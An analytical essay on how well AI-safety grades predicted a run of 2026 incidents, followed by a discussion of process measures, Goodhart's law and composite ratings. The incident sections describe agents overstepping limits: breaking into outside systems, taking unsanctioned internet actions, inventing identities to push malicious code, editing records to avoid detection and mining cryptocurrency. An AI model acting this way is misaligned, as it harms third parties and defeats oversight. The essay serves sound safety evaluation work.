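The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index on 3 June and published the grades on 7 July, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta at the top. Four days later, a large group of OpenAI's agents began attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By early August, companies and outside testers had disclosed several more cases of AI agents acting on other people's systems without permission. The best-documented ones involve Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades.

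### Four cases from April to July

OpenAI and METR both published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July. OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular, a contractor that tests the hacking skills of OpenAI's models. The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a test the institute ran.

| Date | What happened | How it came to light |
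|---|---|---|
| From April | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's cyber tests | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible |
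| July | An OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test run by Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
| 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet during a test run by AISI | AISI noticed on 28 July, told OpenAI on 3 August and disclosed it on 4 August |

OpenAI added that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving other labs in the same test environment, but did not name them.

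The cases differ considerably as evidence about the models. Irregular told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did. The fictional target also happened to share its name with a real domain, so the model appears to have attacked a real website believing it was part of the exercise. That was mainly a failure of the test environment. In AISI's test, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack, but one agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The first case would score low and the second high on both of METR's scales, which cover knowingly exceeding the user's intentions and avoiding detection.

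The incidents also differ in size. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. AISI has found no real-world harm from its test, partly because the volunteer refused the code.

Anthropic's misconfigured tests began in April, when the Future of Life Institute was still collecting evidence, but the reviewers could not have lowered Anthropic's grade for break-ins that nobody had disclosed.

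### Missed risk, more agents or better detection

The simplest explanation is that the grades missed a serious risk. But leading companies may also run more agents, or more capable ones, and they may be better at noticing and reporting what goes wrong. If an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour, the number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly:

published incidents = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × share noticed × share disclosed

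Suppose company A's agents run for 10 million hours and cause ten incidents, of which the company notices nine and discloses all nine. Company B's agents run for 1 million hours and cause five incidents, of which the company notices two and discloses one. Judged by published incidents, company A looks nine times worse, although its agents cause a fifth as many incidents per hour.

| Explanation | Figures needed to test it | Are they public? |
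|---|---|---|
| The grades missed the risk | Incidents per agent-hour at each company, counted in the same way | Not for all nine companies |
| Leading companies run more agents, or more capable ones | Agent-hours with access to tools and networks; number of cyber test runs | METR received unpublished information on agent use from four companies; AISI has published the number of runs in its own test |
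| Leading companies notice and disclose more | Share of runs that someone reviewed, and how many known violations the reviewers caught | AISI reviewed all its runs; there are no such figures for all nine companies |

Without these figures, the clean records of some lower-ranked companies are weak evidence of safety. If a leading company had four incidents and a smaller one ran a fiftieth as many agent-hours at the same incident rate, the smaller company would expect 0.08 incidents and would have none about 92 per cent of the time. Even at ten times that rate, it would have none about 45 per cent of the time.

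The grades did miss the risk in one sense, because none of the index's 37 indicators covers how well a company, or a contractor it hires, isolates agents during a test. The closest indicator covers how a company monitors and controls the models it uses internally. The Future of Life Institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, and says it had to leave out some critical practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

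### How testing creates exposure

All four incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so a company that runs no such tests could not have had this kind of accident. In the evidence for the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe ways of drawing out their models' dangerous abilities, such as giving an agent tools or more attempts. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral list no such methods. Reviewers had good reason to credit the thorough companies, since weak tests miss dangers. But thorough tests also use highly capable agents, often with some of their safeguards off, which could do damage if the test environment fails to contain them.

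The leaders' agents are also better at this kind of work. In earlier tests, AISI had models attack simulated company networks. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10. DeepSeek, by contrast, had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies. An agent that can't finish a simulated attack is unlikely to break into a real organisation, however poorly it follows its instructions.

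Exposure probably explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't make the leading companies any less dangerous. A low rate of incidents per hour is somewhat reassuring to a manager comparing control systems, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion regardless of the rate.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI's record gives little support to the idea that leading companies simply look harder for incidents. Outsiders (Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI) were the first to notice all three cases involving its models. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on a company for a week.

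In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI had said that a system built on one of its most capable models read the full history of all its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and raised an alert when an agent seemed to act against the user's intent or company policy. This answer could have been accurate, because a cyber test may not have counted as a standard deployment. But a reviewer who gave OpenAI credit for this monitor would still have been wrong to infer that OpenAI would quickly notice hundreds of its agents attacking another company.

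Disclosure is also a weaker sign of openness when the news is coming out anyway. Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and OpenAI described the AISI test on the same day as AISI did. OpenAI deserves some credit for detail, since it explained both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions and the test conditions.

Anthropic has the better record of reporting incidents that outsiders might never have noticed. According to the index, the company detected a hacking campaign in September 2025 in which hackers used Claude against about thirty targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published a report on it. Critics said the report lacked the technical detail needed to check its claims, but without the report, the campaign would probably not have appeared among the company's incidents.

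AISI's investigation shows most clearly how much a thorough search can add. An alert about unusual data leaving a test system first led its security team to a single run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them, and found unsanctioned actions in ten, including the first. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

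The highest-graded companies could look worse than they are if other companies search less carefully for incidents, just as the hospitals that scanned most for blood clots looked worse because they found more of them.

### Alibaba's agent and the quieter companies

At least one lower-ranked company has had a comparable incident. During a routine training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, which the research team had not noticed. The researchers then described the incident in a paper.

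ROME has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by frontier standards. An agent therefore does not need exceptional ability to go beyond its task, though it probably does to break into a well-defended organisation. The index does not report that ROME entered another organisation's systems, so the incident was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, someone other than the people running the agent noticed first.

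Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the incident. That is sensible, because marking a company down for publishing such a paper would discourage others from disclosing incidents. But Alibaba's entry includes survey answers about emergency drills and rolling back models, although Alibaba never returned the survey. The answers probably belong to another company, and a reviewer who relied on them could have graded Alibaba too generously.

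The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral contain no agent incidents, but for DeepSeek, at least, this is weak evidence that none occurred. Security researchers found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records that included users' conversations. The company closed it within about half an hour of their warning but never replied to them. It might well also stay silent about an agent incident that only its own staff could see.

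The Alibaba case makes it harder to argue that such incidents come only from competition among the leading developers. It does not establish that they are equally common at other developers, since one published case is compatible with almost any rate.

### What reviewers had noticed about OpenAI

The index gave a more specific warning in its comments than in its grades. OpenAI's staff had used its model widely before outside testing ended, which the Future of Life Institute said left the period of internal use largely unassessed. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff adopted a model widely. It still ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, ahead of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because of the company's broad range of tests and its work with outside testers.

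The comment was more useful than the grade for predicting the summer's events. It identified the period before release as a weak point, and the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was running itself. OpenAI had raised a related danger in its survey answers, writing that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could plausibly sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company if it were inclined to. OpenAI also said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

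But following the recommendation might not have prevented any of the incidents. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, not while staff were using a model for ordinary work. Two of the other incidents happened during outside testing of OpenAI's models, which the reviewers wanted done earlier. If OpenAI had run those tests earlier without isolating the agents better, the same accidents could have happened sooner. The comment was also about GPT-5.5, whereas AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

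The comment seems more prophetic in hindsight than it was. The index covers nine companies on 37 indicators, which makes 333 company-level entries, and after almost any incident a reader could find one that seemed to predict it. The institute made four recommendations to OpenAI, and the other three concerned leaders' power to override the safety advisory group, measurable danger thresholds, and lobbying. None of its four recommendations to Anthropic concerned isolating agents or monitoring tests. The closest was to treat prevention as seriously as detection, which is general enough to apply to nearly any incident.

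The evidence on Anthropic offered some reassurance, including the company's own conclusion that the alignment risk of Opus 4.7 was "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was later among the models that broke into three organisations. The estimate may still be defensible if it refers to catastrophic harm, because misconfigured tests can lead even a well-meaning agent to attack the wrong target. But readers could easily have thought it meant that such break-ins were unlikely.

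Ratings based on tests gave no better warning. Concordia AI had rated Claude and GPT models as low-risk, even for loss of control. METR came closest to a warning when it found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks. AISI explained its July incident in much the same way, saying the agents acted as they did because they were trying to solve the exercise.

### Comparing models within one test

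AISI reported how many times it ran the two models involved, which removes some of the uncertainty about exposure. In its test, AISI asked seven models to attack simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. It deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
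|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AISI reports that unsanctioned actions occurred in ten runs, one of them by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine were by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 looks 8.5 times as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol by raw totals, but it was about seven times as bad per run. If every run had been independent, chance alone would produce a difference in affected runs at least this large about one time in 50.

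However, the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If the nine affected Mythos 5 runs had only three independent origins, the comparison would be 3 in 43 against 1 in 35, a difference that chance could easily produce.

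According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from another lab's agent, since one of its two actions included using an access credential that the agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done less without that agent, so even its low figure isn't purely a measure of its own behaviour.

Conditions also varied within the test. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Unless each model got a similar share of those runs, some of the difference between models may come from the task. AISI doesn't think the fault explains everything, because some agents overstepped even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told them explicitly what they could and couldn't do with their internet access.

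The other five models had no incidents, but this result is hard to interpret. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about 12 per cent of the time. As a group they clearly did better than Mythos 5, but some may have lacked the skill to attempt anything similar.

It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI still considers the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions.

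The test may reflect a single chain of events, which is too little evidence to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI in the index, even though the result taken at face value would do so. The test also left out some of what reviewers credited, because AISI switched off filters of the kind that contributed to Anthropic's grades. It is better evidence about what Mythos 5 may do when a task is hard and nobody is watching closely than about which company is safer.

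### Incident databases as a source for grades

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI, records the whole AISI test as one incident. By that count, Anthropic and OpenAI have one each. Counting affected runs gives Anthropic nine and OpenAI one, and counting actions gives them 17 and two. A grader could defend any of these counts, but they give very different impressions of the two companies.

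A database entry also doesn't settle who was at fault. AISI chose to allow internet access and admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In the other contractor case, Irregular misconfigured the network. Blaming the model's developer for every such incident would give companies a reason to avoid outside testers, but never blaming the developer would overlook what the agents did with the opportunity. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) named the developers in its headline, and many readers will remember the cases that way.

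Experts disagree about how severe AI incidents are, which complicates weighting incidents by severity instead of just counting them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses AI models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. As a check, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers agreed more, at 0.56, on which risk category of the EU's AI Act each incident belonged to.

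Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable such ratings are in general, but the result is a reason not to rely on small differences between them. MIT attributes the result partly to incomplete reports, which would be a particular problem for agent incidents, where most of the evidence is in a company's own logs.

AI models can make the ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69 per cent. With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on the EU categories less often than expected by chance. After the researchers revised the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the two reviewers' level of agreement on every classification, but this test used the same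 ten incidents as the revision. The researchers plan to test future versions on incidents they have held back.

At the time of the update, the tracker used Claude Sonnet 4, so an Anthropic model was classifying incidents that may involve Anthropic. There is no evidence that this biased the results. A grader using severity ratings to compare developers could still have models from several companies classify the same incidents and check where they disagree.

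## When a process rating can stand in for measured risk

The Future of Life Institute's grades gave little warning of the 2026 agent incidents, and most hospital process scores predict deaths only weakly. But a few process measures, such as the lymph-node counts in cancer surgery, did track results. A process rating can replace a risk test if it is a *valid proxy*, meaning that it moves with the risk, for a known reason, even when companies gain from scoring well. Five conditions have to hold:

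- Someone has shown that the practice lowers a measured risk.
- The rating records what a company did, not what it promised.
- Companies still differ enough for the rating to separate them.
- Someone independent has checked the facts.
- The link with risk survives once companies profit from a high score.

Hospital graders use a similar list. *Accountability Measures* (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010) proposed four criteria for any process measure that affects a hospital's payment, accreditation or public reputation. Strong research must link the process to better results, the measure must capture whether staff actually carried out the process, few other steps should lie between the process and the result, and the measure should have little chance of doing harm. Of 28 American measures, 22 passed. Several of the examples below come from the six that failed.

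### The CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs reduced the risk of death, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), an early publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). A fall in extra beats looked like a good substitute for measuring survival because of the link between the beats and sudden death.

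The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly gave the patient either the drug or a placebo. They stopped the comparison early for two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The medical digest Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5 per cent) on placebo. This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

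Counting extra beats was a reasonable way to find patients at high risk, but it was a mistake to assume that removing the beats would remove the risk. The beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs evidently did harm in some other way.

Both problems could arise with AI developers. A safety board may be a sign that a company is careful, but a careless company would get the same credit for setting one up. A practice can also create a new danger, as tests of hacking ability did in the summer of 2026.

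*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a formal check that Prentice proposed in 1989 for substitute measures. An analyst predicts the real outcome from the treatment and the substitute together. If the substitute captures the treatment's whole effect, knowing who got the treatment should add nothing to the prediction. In CAST, knowing this would have added a great deal, because the drugs reduced extra beats but increased deaths. According to later work, even a measure that passes the check may not support causal claims.

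A grader of AI developers could run this check only by using test results in place of the real outcome, which may be a catastrophe that has never happened.

Other substitutes in medicine have failed too. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* cites fluoride treatment, which made bones denser but increased fractures. But such cases can be applied too broadly. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to patients whose heart conditions were quite different from those in the trial. CAST is a reason to ask for evidence about a safety practice, but it doesn't show that the practice fails.

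### What the conditions exclude

One measure that Chassin and colleagues rejected was whether hospitals assess how well the heart pumps in patients with heart failure. Every such patient should have this assessment at some point, but it helps only if doctors then choose the right treatment and deliver it properly. Similarly, test attacks on a model's safeguards help only if the company fixes the flaws they reveal, so a grader would learn more from the share of flaws fixed than from the number of attacks run.

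Even a record of performance can be misleading. American hospitals had to report whether heart-failure patients went home with proper instructions. Thorough instructions and follow-up keep patients out of hospital, but the measure relied on a ticked box or a similar note. A hospital could raise its score by redesigning its form, and researchers found no relation between the scores and how many patients had to return. The same scheme used the drug chart to check whether patients had received aspirin, which is much better evidence. Similarly, an AI developer's test log is better evidence than its statement that it tested the model.

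A measure can also become less useful for comparing performance when nearly everyone scores well on it. In 2002, 49.1 per cent of hospitals gave beta blockers at discharge to more than 90 per cent of eligible heart-attack patients. By 2009, 96.8 per cent of hospitals did. The measure could then only identify the rare hospital that fell below a minimum standard.

Some criteria for AI developers have the opposite problem. Most companies score zero on them, so the scores can identify a leader but can't rank most of the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of its twelve companies zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, while Anthropic got 75 per cent.

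Independent verification matters because a company can mislead people without lying. If a company passes 30 of 50 tests of its safeguards and chooses which ten results to publish, all ten can be passes. An auditor who only confirms that those ten results are genuine will find nothing wrong. If the auditor instead draws ten of the 50 results at random, about six should be passes, and the chance that all ten are passes is only about 0.3 per cent.

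### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people usually apply it to any measure that becomes a target.

A hypothetical safety team has 100 hours to spend before a release. Each hour of testing lowers the risk and adds one point to the company's rating. Each hour of polishing documents adds three points but doesn't lower the risk. While nobody cares about the rating, the team spends all its time on testing and earns 100 points. Then a large customer starts choosing suppliers by their ratings, and managers move 40 hours from testing to documents. The rating rises to 180 (60 + 3 × 40), although the company now does 40 per cent less testing.

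A target can also cause harm when people meet it honestly. Some studies suggested that patients with pneumonia do better if they get antibiotics within a few hours of reaching hospital, so American graders measured how many patients got them within four hours. Chassin and colleagues say this undoubtedly led doctors to give antibiotics to people who did not have pneumonia. The graders later extended the limit to six hours and allowed hospitals to exclude some uncertain cases, but waiting for a firm diagnosis could still lower a hospital's score.

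The damage depends largely on the easiest way to raise the score. Hospitals graded on beta blockers can most easily raise their scores by prescribing them to more eligible patients, and the drug works equally well whatever the doctor's motive. The share of eligible patients who went home with a beta blocker rose from 87.3 per cent in 2002 to 98.3 per cent in 2009. During those years hospitals' scores became public, and Medicare began to penalise hospitals that did not report them. Nearly every hospital took part, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. But the higher score at least came with more treatment, whereas the easiest way to raise the score of a written safety commitment is to improve its wording.

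### Five safety practices

The conditions can be applied to one practice at a time. *Development and application of an indicator assessment tool* describes an expert panel that did something similar for audits of hand washing in hospitals. The panel rated the research behind the audits high but their accuracy only medium to low. Common practices at AI developers are similarly uneven:

| Practice | Evidence that it lowers measured risk | Record of performance | Differences between companies | Outside check | What a reward would encourage |
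|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written pause commitment | Unproven | None until a company reaches the trigger | Mainly in wording | Easy for the text, hard for the decision | Impressive but flexible promises |
| External testing before release | Indirect | Good, if it includes dates and model versions | Large in access and timing | Strong, if the tester can publish freely | Short tests and lenient testers |
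| Bug bounty | Unproven but plausible | Needs figures on fixes as well as rewards | Large in what the bounty covers | Possible with access to reports and fixes | Large rewards with narrow rules |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | The best of the five, but still indirect | Good, if the company keeps full logs | Large in how well safeguards hold | Strong, because outsiders can attack too | Training on known attacks |
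| Whistleblower policy | Unproven | Hard to get, because cases are confidential | Larger in conduct than in wording | Easy for the text, hard for the treatment of staff | Good documents |

Red-teaming has the clearest route to lower risk. Developers can collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them (adversarial training). In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) examined developers' figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards. The success rate fell slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of working.

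Gemini 4 Argon's result in Gray Swan's tracker suggests that newer models can do much better, though the tests may not be comparable. Neither result isolates the effect of red-teaming, because developers changed many other things between models. A better study would attack the same model before and after a round of fixes, using attacks the developer had not seen, since the model might otherwise have learned only to recognise the old ones.

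The best evidence for external testing is that testers find real faults that a company can then repair, as METR did in Anthropic's monitors. Test results can also change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. This supports testing in general more than it supports hiring outsiders. Some of the 2026 incidents happened during outside tests. Such tests are probably still worth the risk, but a grader should give credit for isolating the agents as well as for running the test.

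Bug bounties rely on many people finding flaws that a small team misses. One crowd-sourced study of prompt injection produced more than 60,000 successful attacks, which shows that a crowd can find many. Neither that count nor the size of a company's rewards measures how much harder the models became to attack afterwards. To judge that, a grader would need the number of serious reports, the time the company took to fix them and the success rate of fresh attacks.

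A test of today's model would give the same result whether or not the company had promised to pause. The best evidence for such a commitment would be a case where a company reached its own limit and stopped despite a commercial reason to continue. SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often don't make clear who has the final decision. Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, which is a further reason to give such commitments little weight as evidence of low risk.

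Whistleblower policies are even harder to validate. The number of internal reports means little, because a high count may reflect serious problems or staff who trust the reporting channel. The written policy can also be a poor guide, as it was at Meta. An auditor could at least test whether the channel works by interviewing staff and checking whether managers acted on a sample of reports.

Graders can't easily fill these gaps with expert opinion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and adds that new safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management. Most of the five practices are still sensible precautions, and a company deserves criticism for lacking them, though it may be dangerous even with them in place.

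### The case for process ratings

The best argument for rating practices is that the outcome people care about most can't be measured in time. Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at the same constant rate *r* per year at each developer. The chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the customary 95 per cent level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

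e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no catastrophe has occurred, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of developer-years observed. One year without a catastrophe at five developers therefore rules out only rates above 0.6 per developer per year, the same limit as five such years at a single company. Ruling out rates above 0.01 would take all five companies 60 years without a catastrophe, and their models would be very different long before then.

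Process ratings can also cover models that don't exist yet, because a rule about who can stop a release may apply to later models, while a test result applies to a particular model. SaferAI's researchers note that other dangerous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Relying on that is unwise if the first accident could be irreversible. If advanced models learn to hide dangerous abilities from testers, a strong security team and an effective way for staff to raise concerns could matter more than any benchmark score.

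Process measures are also easier to act on because, as Mant and Hicks point out, a poor score shows what to change. Outcome measures are not automatically better. The trade publication OR Manager reports that when a Joint Commission study applied four criteria to ten hospital outcome measures, only three met all four and five failed at least one.

These are good reasons to grade practices, but the rule of three is an argument only against counting catastrophes, and testing models can still be informative. If 300 attacks on a model's safeguards all fail, the same rule puts the success rate for attacks of that kind below about 1 per cent, and automated testers can run 300 attacks quickly. The result doesn't cover more inventive attacks, but it is direct evidence about the model, unlike a policy document.

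The argument for using a process rating is stronger for future models, because they can't be tested yet. But a rating of a company's practices helps only if the company keeps them, and companies have already weakened several commitments. A process rating may be the best evidence available about future models and still not be a good estimate of their risk.

### Combining the two grades

A grader who has both kinds of evidence can average them, publish them separately or require a minimum on each. Suppose that three companies get these scores out of 100, where a higher test score means a safer model:

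| Company | Practices | Tests | Average | At least 50 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | No |
| B | 40 | 80 | 60 | No |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes |

The tied average doesn't show that A needs to fix its model while B needs to fix its procedures. Averaging also puts C last, even though C is the only company without a score below 50. Changing the weights would break the tie between A and B but could never put C first. The weighted scores of A and B always add up to 120, so at least one of them is 60 or more.

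The choice of weights is also a problem in hospital ratings. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, warn that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. One American safety score originally gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery, because it gave more weight to common events and ignored how much harm each could do. An AI index that weighted incidents this way could count many rude answers more heavily than a rare but dangerous answer about weapons.

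Missing results can distort an average further. Some schemes average whatever scores a hospital has. Under that rule, company A could raise its overall score from 60 to 80 by refusing to have its model tested. The Summer 2026 index had no benchmark results for Meta, so the problem is not just hypothetical. Barclay and colleagues found a similar pattern in Medicare's star ratings, where hospitals that reported on more areas tended to do worse. They could not tell how much of that came from the scoring method rather than real differences in quality.

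Publishing the grades separately avoids most of these problems, because readers can see which kind of evidence is missing and decide what matters for their own purpose. But *Improving benchmarking by using an explicit framework* argues that a single composite score is easier to explain and may push providers to compete on quality, although it found little evidence that such rankings had changed patients' choices. A website could offer a compromise by letting readers set their own weights for the ranking.

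When a buyer or regulator has to say yes or no, a minimum on each grade is better than an average because good documents can't make up for a dangerous model. It also gives companies a reason to take part in testing, since a company with no test result would not pass. The disadvantage is that small measurement errors can change the result near the limit. If C's true scores were both 55 and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, C would have an 84 per cent chance of reaching 50 on each grade but only a 71 per cent chance of reaching it on both, so it would fail almost three times in ten because of measurement error.

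Hospital star ratings are similarly unstable. Simulations suggest that about 30 per cent of American hospitals would change their rating from one year to the next by chance. Graders can reduce the problem by repeating tests and by publishing the probability that each company really meets the minimum.

They also need to tie the minimum to an actual level of danger. A score of 50 on a test of dangerous biology requests could mean that the model answers half of them, even though 50 sounds like a modest pass.
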